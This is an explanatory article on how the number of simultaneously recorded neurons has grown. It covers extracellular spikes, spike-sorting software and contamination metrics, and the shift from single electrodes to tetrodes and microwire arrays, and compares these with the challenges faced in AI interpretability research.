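# The growth in how many neurons can be recorded at once, and whether AI interpretability is on a similar curve

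## What an electrode hears, and what an interpretability researcher reads

Neural recording measures electrical signals from individual nerve cells. In the 1950s, a neuroscientist with a metal electrode could record one or two cells at a time in an animal's brain. Neuroscientists can now record thousands at once, and the number has grown almost exponentially, doubling about every seven years. AI interpretability is a much younger field. Its researchers try to work out how artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, arrive at their outputs. They also face an enormous number of small parts that work mostly in combination.

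### Spikes, and how a wire picks them up

The brain's neurons are separate cells that connect at junctions called synapses. Each neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. When input from other neurons pushes that voltage past a threshold, the neuron produces a pulse about a millisecond long, called an action potential or spike. Edgar Adrian recorded these pulses from single cells in the 1920s, starting with sense organs. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (Meshulam and Bialek, 2024) describes the pulses as discrete and identical. A neuron can therefore vary little except when and how often it fires, so a list of its spike times captures most of what it sends to other cells.

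During a spike, channels in the membrane open and positively charged sodium ions rush into the cell. The fluid just outside loses positive charge, so its voltage dips relative to fluid farther away. Potassium ions then flow out more slowly and cause a smaller swing in the other direction. A wire insulated except at its tip picks up the dip if the tip is close enough, and neuroscientists call this extracellular recording. *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings* (Obien, Deligkaris and colleagues, 2015) puts the signal at tens to hundreds of microvolts (millionths of a volt), compared with tens of millivolts inside the cell.

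The signal is so much weaker outside the cell because the fluid there conducts well. *LFPy*, a paper on software for simulating such recordings, explains that voltages at different points in the fluid stay nearly equal, whereas the membrane resists current and can hold a difference about a hundred times larger. A typical value comes from *Multiplexed, High Density Electrophysiology with Nanofabricated Neural Probes*, which reports recordings from the thalamus of an anaesthetised mouse. The largest spike from each cell averaged 150 microvolts, with a standard deviation of 80, and the equipment could reliably detect spikes down to 40 or 50 microvolts.

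Recording from inside a cell gives a far stronger signal than recording with an extracellular wire, which only has to be near the cell. But each cell recorded from inside needs its own glass pipette and bulky positioning device. When Obien and colleagues surveyed the field, the most cells anyone had recorded this way at once was four in a living brain and twelve in tissue outside the body.

The voltage an electrode picks up from a neuron falls quickly with distance. Around an idealised point source in a uniform conductor, voltage is inversely proportional to distance, so doubling the distance halves the signal. A neuron's signal falls faster, because current that enters one part of the cell leaves at another, and from afar the two contributions partly cancel. Neto, Lopes and colleagues (2016), in *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings*, measured this fall in the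 cortex of anaesthetised rats. They lowered a silicon probe with 32 or 128 recording sites into the tissue, then steered a glass pipette towards it until the pipette met a cell. They used the pipette to record exactly when that cell fired, and by averaging the probe's voltage around those moments they could recover even a spike buried in noise. Large spikes appeared only within about 50 micrometres (roughly the width of a fine human hair) of the nearest site. Between 50 and 150 micrometres, the signal ranged from 38 down to 5 microvolts. Beyond that, no recognisable spike remained, even in the average.

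Other estimates of the reach differ. Obien and colleagues give about 100 micrometres, while *Discovering optimal features for neuron-type identification from extracellular recordings* reports that simulated neurons produced spikes of at least 20 microvolts out to only 35 micrometres on average. Neto and colleagues suspect that cell shape explains part of the disagreement. Many cortical neurons have one long branch, and a probe running alongside it can pick up the same cell over hundreds of micrometres. The paired measurements by Neto and colleagues are the most direct of these estimates, but the sample is small, at 23 cells from the cortex of one species.

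Neto and colleagues calculate that one recording site should pick up roughly 10 to 15 neurons, given a reach of 50 micrometres and the density of cells in cortex. Researchers then have to separate the neurons' mixed signals, a step called spike sorting. To record many more neurons, they need more sites in more places.

### What one electrode could teach

Much of what neuroscientists know about the brain came from recording one cell at a time. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex of cats in 1958, and for about a month the cells would not respond to the spots of light they shone on the retina. Hubel (1981), in his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, describes the cell that changed this. They recorded from it for nine hours and got nowhere for the first three or four. Then, as they slid a glass slide with a black dot into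 the apparatus, the cell fired a rapid burst. It was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the line was within a narrow range of angles.

*Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) is based on 45 cells, each studied for two to nine hours. For most of the cells, Hubel and Wiesel could map a receptive field, the patch of retina where light changes the cell's firing. One cell responded strongly to a narrow vertical slit of light but did not respond to the same slit turned horizontal or to a large spot that covered the whole field. Its map showed that light on a long central strip excited the cell and light on either side suppressed it. A vertical slit could fall on the strip alone, but the other two stimuli covered both regions, so excitation and suppression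 cancelled out.

Such experiments need one stable electrode and a lot of patience. The experimenter varies the stimulus, repeats it, and learns what makes the cell fire. In similar work with epilepsy patients, using fine wires deep in the brain, researchers have found cells that respond to very specific things. The Transmitter's *Tracking single neurons in the human brain reveals new insight into language* describes the 2005 discovery of "concept cells", which respond to one particular person or thing in any form. One such cell might respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston, whether the patient sees her photograph, hears her name or only thinks of her.

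### Why it matters to record neurons at the same time

Hubel also recalls in his lecture that Vernon Mountcastle, a colleague at Johns Hopkins, had just reported on some 900 cells from the part of the cortex that handles touch, which Hubel calls an astronomic number for those days. Hubel and Wiesel could not catch up, so they numbered their first cell 3000. When Mountcastle visited, their electrode happened to be picking up three cells at once, numbers 3007 to 3009. All three responded to the same orientation, but none of the three scientists realised this implied that neighbouring cells in the visual cortex sit in columns that share an orientation.

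A patient experimenter can find an arrangement like that one cell at a time, but some facts, such as which neurons fire together, can only be found by recording cells simultaneously. A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from one repetition, or trial, to the next. Pairs of simultaneously recorded neurons tend to share this variation, so when one fires more than its average, the other probably does too. Researchers measure this by correlating the two cells' spike counts over many repetitions of one stimulus, as *Understanding Sensory Information Processing Through Simultaneous Multi-area Population Recordings* explains. Someone who recorded the two cells on different days would know each cell's average but could not compute the correlation. Even a single cell's variability is hard to interpret from that cell alone, because it may come from chance events at the cell's own synapses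 or, as *Variance in population firing rate as a measure of slow time-scale correlation* points out, from other neurons that nobody recorded.

A single electrode also cannot show what a population does on one trial. One cell fires too few spikes, too irregularly, to give a clear reading in a fraction of a second, so researchers average over many trials, which can mislead. Suppose a neuron jumps from 10 to 30 spikes per second when an animal decides, and the jump comes at a different moment on each trial. The average over a hundred trials is a smooth ramp, even though no single trial had one. Neuroscientists have argued for years over whether activity in decision experiments really ramps or steps. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reviews that dispute and reports that, in its statistical models, a ramp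 fit the dopamine signal better on about half of the trials and a step on the other half.

Recording many neurons at once lets researchers average over cells instead of over trials. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 neurons simultaneously in the parietal cortex of monkeys judging which way a cloud of dots was drifting. They combined the activity into one weighted sum, which rose in the familiar ramp when averaged over trials but wandered on single trials. The traces from different trials spread apart over time, much as expected if the animal were adding up noisy evidence.

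In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015) used 96 to 196 simultaneous signals, each from one neuron or a small cluster, to follow monkeys' choices between two targets. They first fitted a weighted sum of these signals to trials on which only one target was reachable. Shortly before the movement, it identified the correct target on 99% of those trials in one monkey and 94% in the other. They then applied it to trials on which the monkey could choose freely. Usually the activity settled quickly on one target, but on some trials it indicated one and then switched to the other before the arm had moved. Averaging over trials would have hidden these apparent changes of mind.

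Simultaneous recording also makes it possible to test the common assumption that the activity of all the neurons in a population follows the same course on a given trial. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* uses neurons recorded in the same session to examine whether the activity of some might instead move towards one choice while that of others moves towards the opposite one.

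Recording one summed signal from many cells is much easier, but it does not separate the activity of individual cells. Meshulam and Bialek describe a demonstration from the 1930s in which Adrian sat with his eyes closed and electrodes on his scalp while an oscilloscope showed a rhythm of about ten cycles per second. When someone asked him to add two numbers in his head, the rhythm disappeared. This showed that mental arithmetic changes the brain's electrical activity, but not which cells are involved. *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes* (Steinmetz, Koch and colleagues, 2018) calls electrophysiology the gold standard because it reveals individual neurons, with fine timing, anywhere in the brain. Several groups used it to record pairs of individual neurons in the 1960s, and systematic attempts to record more followed in the 1980s.

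### Activations, weights and features

An artificial neural network is a program that does arithmetic, though its name and some of its layout come from the brain. In its simplest form it consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to produce its activation. The weights are analogous to the strengths of synapses. Training sets them by comparing the network's output with the desired output on a huge number of examples and adjusting each weight a little to reduce the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

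Anyone who has the weights of such a network can run it, read every activation exactly, and repeat the same trial with one number changed. Interpretability researchers don't have to deal with the neuroscientist's 50-micrometre limit or noise from distant cells, but finding out what the numbers mean is hard.

An obvious first step is to pick one unit and search for the inputs that drive it, as Hubel and Wiesel did. Sometimes this works very well. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues described units in an image classifier that respond to curves at a particular angle, similar to the cells in the cat. They also described a unit in the same network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. No single concept covers all three, and a high activation does not show which one is in the picture.

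The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units and letting the patterns overlap. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A concept corresponds to a direction in that space, which need not line up with any axis. A space with a thousand axes has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and concepts on such directions interfere with one another only slightly. This works as long as few concepts are present at once, which is usually true of ordinary text and images.

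Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed the effect on a very small scale in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained networks to compress five inputs into two units and then reconstruct them. The networks kept only two of the inputs when they were usually active together, but kept all five when each was rarely active, with directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

Interpretability researchers call a direction a feature when they take it to stand for one concept. Anyone can compute with a direction, but the claim that it stands for cats, say, is an interpretation that needs a test. Researchers usually find features in bulk with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. This resembles spike sorting, which also separates a mixture. But the neurons near an electrode exist as separate objects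 whether or not anyone sorts their spikes, and Neto and colleagues could check on one of them with a pipette. For a feature in a large network, there is usually no independent object to check.

The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown for about seventy years, through several changes of technology. Meshulam and Bialek find that it grew at essentially the same pace in the last decade as in the five decades before. Some people who worry about AI safety hope that tools for inspecting AI models will improve in the same way, with each generation of researchers able to read more of a network than the last. Does the history of the electrode give them a reason to expect this, and what would they have to count to find out?

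## What counts as one recorded neuron

Plotting the growth of neural recording requires deciding what counts as one recorded neuron, and several measures of a recording's size are easy to confuse. A recording site is one exposed metal contact. A channel is one stream of voltage that the equipment amplifies and stores. Neuropixels probes, silicon needles now used in many laboratories, can have 960 sites but only 384 channels (Bod, Rokai and colleagues, 2022, *From End to End*), so the experimenter chooses which sites to connect. A unit is a group of spikes that software has attributed to one cell. Hill, Mehta and Kleinfeld (2011), in *Quality Metrics to Accompany Spike Sorting of Extracellular Signals*, explain that neuroscientists say "unit" rather than "neuron" because the grouping is a statistical inference. The yield is the number of well-isolated units per channel or per probe. The simultaneous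 count is the number of neurons recorded at the same time in one animal.

Channels, units and units that pass quality checks are different counts and can't be used interchangeably. *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* (Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour session with six 384-channel probes at the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics in Seattle. From the 2,304 channels, the software returned 4,563 units, or about 760 per probe, before any quality check. Across all 3,126 probes that the institute had processed by August 2025, a classifier judged an average of about 320 units per probe to be neural rather than noise, and about 225 per probe passed the institute's quality thresholds. On a 384-channel probe, 225 is well under one unit per channel. The number of neurons counted on a probe therefore depends heavily on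 how strict the checks are.

An electrode also picks up far more cells than researchers can separate. Henze, Borhegyi and colleagues (2000), in *Intracellular features predicted by extracellular recordings in the hippocampus in vivo*, recorded simultaneously from inside and outside the same cells. Their measurements imply that an electrode can detect a cell up to about 140 micrometres away, and a cylinder of that radius in rat cortex holds about 1,000 neurons. Roughly 100 of them lie within 50 micrometres, where spikes are large enough to sort. The cylinder surrounds a four-wire electrode, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 10 to 15 cells per site that Neto and colleagues calculate. In practice researchers isolate only a small fraction of the 1,000, because the others are silent, damaged by the electrode or too faint.

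### From voltage to units

Spike sorting starts from one voltage trace per channel, sampled about 30,000 times a second. Most modern programs follow the same sequence of steps (*Opening the black box*, 2026). Kilosort, which dates from 2016, is the most widely used program for Neuropixels data. *Spike sorting with Kilosort4* (Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) describes its fourth version in enough detail to follow a spike through every step.

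The program first cleans the voltage. At each moment it subtracts the median across all channels, which removes interference they share, such as electrical noise in the room. It then filters out frequencies below 300 cycles per second, which mostly reflect the summed activity of many cells. Whitening then reduces the correlations between neighbouring channels, so that spikes from cells 100 to 1,000 micrometres away interfere less.

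Next the program corrects for drift. Brain tissue is soft, and the probe can move up or down relative to it, sometimes by 40 micrometres or more. A cell's spikes may therefore be largest at one site and later at another. Kilosort4 estimates this movement in two-second steps, then interpolates the voltages to approximate what each site would have recorded if the probe had stayed still.

The traditional way to detect spikes is to set a voltage threshold and cut out a millisecond or two of signal whenever the trace crosses it. A high threshold misses small spikes, while a low one lets in noise. Hill and colleagues add that a very low threshold can also hide real spikes, because the software usually ignores a short period after each detection.

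Kilosort4 instead compares the voltage with templates, which are typical spike shapes spread over several channels. Suppose W is a template scaled to length one and D is a stretch of data. The best-fitting multiple of W is (W·D)W, and subtracting it from D reduces the squared length of D by (W·D)². The program looks for where and when this reduction peaks. It begins with 46,080 generic templates, one for every combination of 1,536 positions, six waveforms and five spatial sizes. The first pass keeps only one spike in each neighbourhood, so it typically misses about half of them, but it finds enough to show what spikes look like in this recording. The program groups the spikes it found, averages each group into a new template and searches again. This time it runs 50 rounds, subtracting every spike it finds and searching the remainder, which can expose a small spike underneath a large one.

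Kilosort4 then summarizes each spike by measuring how strongly six standard waveform components are present on each of ten or so nearby channels, after removing the contribution of overlapping spikes. These numbers, called the spike's features, capture both its shape and its position.

Spikes from one cell should have similar features, so the program looks for clusters. It works through the probe in sections 40 micrometres long and links each spike to the spikes most like it. Starting from 200 provisional groups, it repeatedly moves each spike to the group that contains most of the spikes it is linked to, with a penalty that stops large groups from absorbing small ones. This usually produces too many groups, which is better than too few because the next step can merge groups from the same cell more easily than it could correctly split a group that mixes cells.

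Kilosort4 decides whether two groups of spikes belong together by checking whether the distribution of their features has one peak or two, and by comparing their firing times. After each spike, a neuron cannot fire again for a few milliseconds, an interval called the refractory period. Two groups from different neurons will sometimes have spikes a millisecond apart by chance, but two groups from the same neuron almost never will. If these near-coincidences occur less than a quarter as often as expected by chance, and the shortfall is too large to be luck, the program merges the groups even when their spike shapes differ.

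The last step is curation, in which people or further programs decide which units to keep. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (2015) warns that people's judgements vary with how much they mind foreign spikes compared with missed ones. Many laboratories now also apply fixed thresholds, but not all use the same ones, so a unit can count as a neuron in one laboratory and not in another. The default settings of Buccino and colleagues reject a unit that was undetectable for more than 20% of the recording, that seems to have lost too many spikes below the detection threshold, or that has too many spikes within the refractory period. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many groups, instead requires 90% confidence that less than 10% of a unit's spikes are foreign, according to *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (2025). *Power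 Pixels* (2026) adds that the unit's median spike must exceed 50 microvolts.

*KIASORT* (2026) introduces a newer sorter that tracks each neuron separately, whereas Kilosort4 assumes that neighbouring cells drift together. In its developers' simulations, it performed about as well as Kilosort4 when the cells didn't drift or all drifted alike, and better when they drifted differently. The Allen Institute still uses Kilosort4 by default.

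### Estimating foreign spikes from the refractory period

The refractory period also lets researchers estimate how impure a unit is without knowing the right answer. If two spikes in a unit are closer together than one neuron could produce, at least one of them is foreign. Hill and colleagues turn the number of such violations into an estimate of contamination:

r = 2(τR − τC) × N² × (1 − f) × f / T

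Here r is the expected number of violations, N is the number of spikes in the unit, T is the length of the recording and f is the fraction of spikes that are foreign. τR is the refractory period, and τC is how long the software ignores further spikes after each detection.

If a unit has 18,000 spikes in an hour, or five per second, and 10% of them are foreign, then 16,200 are genuine. If the refractory period is 2 milliseconds and the software ignores nothing, each genuine spike has a forbidden window of 2 milliseconds on either side, and together these windows take up about 65 seconds of the hour. The 1,800 foreign spikes arrive on average once every two seconds, so about 32 of them land in a window.

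A researcher works in the opposite direction, using the 32 violations to estimate that 10% of the unit's spikes came from another cell. This contamination is easy to underestimate because 32 violations are less than 0.2% of 18,000 spikes. Even if half of the spikes came from another cell, the formula would predict only 90 violations, or 0.5%.

Because the formula contains N squared, the share of spikes that violate the refractory period rises with the firing rate. Vincent and Economo (2024) calculate in *Assessing Cross-Contamination in Spike-Sorted Electrophysiology Data* that a violation rate of 0.5% means about 5% foreign spikes in a unit that fires 20 times a second, but about 50% in one that fires three times a second. Many published studies nevertheless accept units below a fixed violation rate, usually between 0.1% and 1%, which can keep badly mixed slow units and exclude much cleaner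 fast ones.

The formula also assumes that foreign spikes arrive independently of genuine ones. If two cells tend to fire at different times, their spikes rarely collide and the estimate comes out too low. A unit with no violations may therefore still contain spikes from more than one neuron. The length of the refractory period varies between cell types and brain regions, so the International Brain Laboratory tries a range of values, from 0.5 to 10 milliseconds in the version that *Power Pixels* implements. When violations are few, chance strongly affects the estimate. Vincent and Economo find that an accurate estimate takes hundreds of minutes of recording for a unit that fires only once or twice a second. Some people delete the offending spikes, but this makes matters worse because most foreign spikes cause no violation, so the unit looks clean while staying almost as contaminated as before.

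Averages over many units are much more reliable than estimates for single ones. Vincent and Economo applied their own version of the formula, which allows for changing firing rates, to 12 public datasets. The median unit had an estimated 3.1% foreign spikes in the cleanest datasets and 50% in the worst. Averaged over the datasets, the median was about 13% and the mean about 24%, which suggests many fairly clean units and a minority of very mixed ones. Some of the datasets had probably not been curated, so the worst figures may partly describe units that the researchers who recorded them would not have used. Even so, the units in a public file cannot all be counted as well-isolated neurons.

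### Testing sorters on spikes whose source is known

Refractory violations don't reveal cells that a sorter has missed altogether. To measure how many it misses, researchers need ground truth, meaning recordings in which they know independently when a cell fired. The best ground truth comes from paired recordings like those of Neto and colleagues, in which a second electrode is inside or touching the cell. These experiments are hard, and Buccino and colleagues note that the existing datasets cover no more than a few dozen neurons.

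In *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals*, Dhawale, Poddar and colleagues (2017) tested their sorter, FAST, on five of these recordings from the hippocampus of anaesthetised rats. FAST matched a benchmark for the best result standard clustering could achieve on the same data. But each recording lasted only four to six minutes, too short to test how well a sorter handles hours of drift. The five cells also had weaker signals than the units in the team's own experiments, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 8 compared with 15.

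Simulations can supply many more neurons. Pachitariu and colleagues used spike shapes from real recordings to build artificial recordings, each with 600 known neurons and a particular pattern of drift. They scored each neuron as 1 minus the rate of false spikes minus the rate of missed spikes, and counted it as found if the score exceeded 0.8. From the same voltages, Kilosort4 found 80 to 90% of the neurons, while IronClust, the best program from outside the Kilosort family, generally found about 50%. Some other programs matched IronClust when drift was moderate but did far worse when it was large. Kilosort4 also returned roughly 50 to 100 units per simulation that looked clean but matched no neuron well enough. These were probably fragments of neurons, and researchers in a real experiment would not know to exclude them from the count.

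The team that developed Kilosort4 also designed that test, so a test by another group is useful. Buccino and colleagues added 4,800 artificial spike trains to real Neuropixels recordings, a few at a time, and ran two versions of Kilosort on them. They set a loose criterion, counting a unit as a match if its accuracy was at least 0.2. Accuracy is the number of correctly assigned spikes divided by the total of correct, missed and false ones. Kilosort4 matched 3,652 of the 4,800, or 76%, and the older Kilosort2.5 matched 3,046, or 63%.

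These results support the claim that Kilosort4 is better than its predecessor, though its hit rate is lower than in its developers' simulations. The newer program recovered about 20% more of the added neurons from the same kind of recording, with no change to the electrodes, so part of any growth in neuron counts may come from software. Buccino and colleagues warn that even small differences in software version or settings can produce very different results.

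Without ground truth, researchers have to judge units by indirect measures, whose usefulness varies between sorters. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* (2020) compared several of these measures with true accuracy on simulated recordings. For IronClust, refractory violations and signal-to-noise ratio helped to predict which units were accurate. For Kilosort2 and MountainSort4, only firing rate did. A threshold that removes inaccurate units from one sorter's output may therefore do little for another's.

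### Cases that are hard to count

A spike spreads over 50 micrometres or more, and sites on modern probes are often about 20 micrometres apart, so one neuron may show up on ten sites at once but still counts as one. The extra sites help distinguish it from its neighbours because each site picks it up at a different strength. Four-wire electrodes separate neurons in the same way. But a spike sorter may fit two templates to the same spikes and report the neuron twice. The pipeline of Buccino and colleagues looks for units that share too many spikes and removes the duplicates.

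When a sorter merges two neurons, the count falls by one, but the merged unit can also cause a more serious scientific error. If one cell responds to a sound and its neighbour to a light, the merged unit appears to respond to both, and an experimenter could mistake this for a property of single neurons in that area. Hill and colleagues simulated a milder case, in which 20% of a unit's spikes came from a second cell with a different preference. The unit's response curve gained a false second peak. Such a unit may still be useful, for instance when the goal is only to predict movement from the activity of a whole population, but it should not count as a well-isolated neuron.

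An extracellular electrode can identify a cell only by its spikes, so a neuron that never fires during the session cannot be counted, however close it is to a recording site. Cells that fire very rarely are also easy to miss. FAST, for example, needs at least 15 similar spikes in a block of 1,000 to form a group, and it searches the ungrouped spikes several times to find quieter cells. Recorded populations therefore tend to over-represent active neurons. The count can also rise with the same equipment if the animal does something that makes more of the nearby cells fire.

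Drift can raise or lower the count. If the probe shifts suddenly, a sorter may count one neuron as two units, one before the shift and one after. Pachitariu and colleagues saw this in their simulations, where several programs returned many neurons with a score of exactly 0.5 because each unit held half of the spikes. Slower changes can make two cells look alike, and the sorter may merge them. A cell can also move out of range while another comes into range. If the two were never detectable at the same time, they add only one to the simultaneous count. The rule that a unit must be present for at least 80% of the recording handles this reasonably well over an hour or two, but the problem matters more over months. Dhawale and colleagues accumulated 2,572 units across several rats and over time, far more than one of their 64-channel implants could follow at once.

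The largest counts come from pooling neurons across sessions. By August 2025 the Allen Institute's pipeline had processed 1,287 sessions and found more than a million neural units, compared with the 4,563 sorted units from the six-probe session. Brain-wide maps that combine recordings from many mice use pooled totals like this. A pooled total can show which kinds of response occur in a region and how common they are, but not which cells fire together. It also grows whenever a laboratory repeats an experiment. The institute's pipeline processed about 17 sessions a week, so its total would have kept growing without better probes.

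## Wires, tetrodes and electrode arrays

Researchers can record more neurons at once by telling apart more cells at each location or by putting electrodes in more locations. Tetrodes, which are bundles of four fine wires, let them tell more cells apart, while arrays of separate wires or silicon needles let them record from more locations. Together these tools raised the number of neurons recorded at once from one or two to several hundred. But each recording site needed its own wire out of the brain, so the wiring became harder to manage as sites were added.

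### Single electrodes

*Simultaneous individual recordings from many cerebral neurons* (Krüger, 1983) reviewed the early attempts to record several cells together. Krüger traced the first one to a 1929 experiment on a nerve in a frog's leg, according to Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*. The lab's own running tally of such experiments starts in about 1950, when researchers began to use several electrodes at once. *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface* (Mitrasinovic, Brown and colleagues, 2018) dates the first long-term implants in the cortex of monkeys to the 1950s.

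McNaughton (2025) recalls in *Neuronal Ensemble Recording and the Search for the Cell Assembly* that in the late 1970s the technology could still handle only one or two neurons at a time. Part of the difficulty was a trade-off in electrode shape, which *Methods for Neural Ensemble Recordings* (2008) describes. A sharp tip picks up signals only from very close by, so the experimenter has to steer it right up to a cell. That cell's spikes then stand out clearly, but the electrode can lose them if the brain moves even slightly. A blunt wire picks up signals from farther away and tolerates movement, but it records several cells at once.

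Researchers at the time had only a crude way to separate such a mixture, a circuit called a Schmitt trigger that puts out a pulse whenever the voltage crosses a chosen level. McNaughton tried this in the hippocampus of rats in the early 1980s and found noisy signals of 50 to 150 microvolts that clearly came from many cells. No single level could pick out one cell cleanly, especially because the main cells of the hippocampus often fire in bursts, with each spike smaller than the one before.

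Researchers who worked with monkeys mostly avoided the problem by using sharp electrodes to record cells one after another over many weeks. Later systems let them position 2 to 16 sharp electrodes independently. These systems recorded roughly one cell per electrode, usually in a single brain area and only for a short time. Each additional cell required another electrode with its own drive.

### From two wires to four

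McNaughton was then working in London with John O'Keefe, who had discovered place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. After hearing a talk on how animals locate a sound by comparing its loudness and timing at the two ears, McNaughton realised that two electrode tips at different distances from a neuron should pick up its spikes at different amplitudes. O'Keefe suggested twisting two 30-micrometre wires together. They fed one wire's signal to an oscilloscope's horizontal axis and the other's to its vertical axis. Spikes that had looked identical on one wire now often pointed in different directions on the screen, so they had to come from different cells.

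McNaughton, O'Keefe and Barnes explain the principle in *The stereotrode* (1983). A spike's height on each wire depends on the spike's strength and the cell's distance from that wire's tip. Dividing one height by the other cancels the strength and leaves only the effect of the distances. If a cell's spikes shrink during a burst, they should shrink in the same proportion on both wires. McNaughton and colleagues used this method to separate up to five cells on two wires.

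Two wires still leave some cells indistinguishable. The table shows invented spike heights, in microvolts, for three cells near a bundle of four wires.

| | Wire 1 | Wire 2 | Wire 3 | Wire 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 120 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Cell A, late in a burst | 60 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Cell B | 120 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Cell C | 120 | 60 | 60 | 90 |

A researcher with only wire 1 would see 120-microvolt spikes from all three cells and might count the cells as one. Adding wire 2 distinguishes cell B, but telling A from C also requires wire 3 or 4. With wire 1 alone, the researcher could also mistake the small spikes late in A's burst for those of another cell. Their relative sizes across the four wires match those of A's larger spikes, so the researcher can assign them to A.

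Four tips are the natural choice because, in the simplest model, a cell has four unknowns: its three position coordinates and the strength of its spike. McNaughton and his colleagues knew in 1983 that, in theory, they should use four tips arranged as a tetrahedron. But amplifiers were expensive, and O'Keefe did not want to take them from the laboratory's other recording setup. Their two groups began using four wires about ten years later.

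In real recordings, noise blurs the proportions shown in the table, especially for small spikes. The proportions also shift somewhat during a burst, because each spike spreads a different distance into the cell's branches. Even so, one tetrode can separate up to a couple of dozen neurons, according to *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*. McNaughton writes that the two-wire recordings also showed that many supposed single neurons in the earlier literature were mixtures of several.

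### A hundred cells in one rat

To use many tetrodes at once, McNaughton's group built a device called a hyperdrive, which pushes each tetrode through its own curved tube. Matthew Wilson and McNaughton used it in 1993 to lower 12 tetrodes into the hippocampus of each of three rats. The tetrodes sat 250 to 300 micrometres apart, too far for two of them to pick up many of the same cells. They recorded 82, 73 and 148 neurons in the three rats, and McNaughton describes the work as the first simultaneous recording of more than 100 neurons in a living brain. Each rat had 48 channels, so the recordings yielded 1.5 to 3.1 neurons per channel.

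Wilson and McNaughton used these cells to work out where each rat was. They mapped how fast each cell fired at each location in one half of a box. Then, for each second of the rat's movement, they compared the firing rates of the whole population with the rates expected at each location and chose the closest match. After they subtracted the error of the tracking system, the estimates were off by about 5 centimetres in two rats and 2 centimetres in the rat with the most recorded cells. These figures probably understate the error a little, because they tested the maps on the same minutes of running they had used to make them.

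The experiment also gave an early indication of how much recording more neurons improves accuracy. When Wilson and McNaughton repeated the analysis with random subsets of cells, the error in the rat's estimated position fell as they included more cells. They extrapolated that locating a rat to within a centimetre would take about 130 cells using one second of spikes, or about 380 using a tenth of a second.

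Only 40 of the 148 neurons gave significant information about the rat's location in the familiar half of the box, and most of the rest were nearly silent there. Wilson and McNaughton had found the cells while the rat was resting or asleep, when most hippocampal neurons fire at least occasionally.

They then removed a partition so that the rats could explore the other half of the box for the first time. The estimates there were much less accurate at first but improved within minutes as the cells' firing became more consistent. Meanwhile, the map of the familiar half stayed largely intact. An earlier single-cell study had found no difference between first and later visits for most cells. A rat can explore a place for the first time only once, so an experimenter who records one cell per session cannot follow how a population changes during that visit.

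Simultaneous recording also let researchers look for patterns that recur without visible behaviour. *Reactivation of hippocampal ensemble memories during sleep* (1994) reports that cells that fired together when a rat was in a particular place also tended to fire together when it slept afterwards, more than they had in sleep before the task. Cells that fired in separate places did not show this increase. The number of pairs researchers can check grows roughly with the square of the number of cells, so 150 cells give about 11,000 pairs.

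Tetrodes became the standard tool for recording single neurons in rodents, and McNaughton counts more than 10,000 published articles that report their use. Bod and colleagues note that they are rarely used in people. The number of neurons recorded at once, however, did not keep rising at its earlier rate. In 2017 the Simons Foundation's *Coming Soon* still called tetrodes the most commonly used technology for single-neuron recordings in rodents. It put the typical yield of existing electrode systems for rodents at between one neuron and a few tens, or 100 to 200 in the hippocampus, which is close to what Wilson and McNaughton had obtained from their best rat 24 years earlier.

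The main obstacle was the work involved. McNaughton estimates that making the tetrodes, loading them into the drive and lowering them over several days took about a month per animal. Each hair-thin wire also had to be connected to a circuit board. Soldering the wires was so troublesome that his group, then in Arizona, jammed them into place with cactus needles instead. After the recording, someone had to draw boundaries by hand around the clusters of spikes from each tetrode.

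A laboratory can add more tetrodes, but this takes more work. Luan, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Emerging Penetrating Neural Electrodes*, describe an experiment that used 128 tetrodes in 13 regions of a mouse's brain, which provided 512 channels. They point out that adding copies of the same device increases the implant's total volume without packing the recording sites more densely. It also lengthens the surgery, and the wiring can become too heavy for a rodent to carry without support.

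### Microwires in many places

The other approach is to spread out single wires so that each one samples different tissue. The experimenter can no longer compare the same spike on several wires, as with a tetrode, but can record from several brain regions at once. According to *Methods for Neural Ensemble Recordings*, the wires are usually tungsten or stainless steel, 12 to 50 micrometres thick, and insulated except at the tip. Thicker wires damage more tissue and make single cells harder to isolate, while thinner ones tend to bend as they enter the brain.

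*Reconstructing the engram* (1997) reports recording up to 100 neurons at once in rats, from 48 wires in the brain stem, thalamus and cortex. On average, 86% of the wires picked up at least one neuron that the researchers could isolate, and they isolated 2.3 neurons per wire. If the second average covers only the working wires, the yield was about 95 neurons per animal, or about two per implanted wire.

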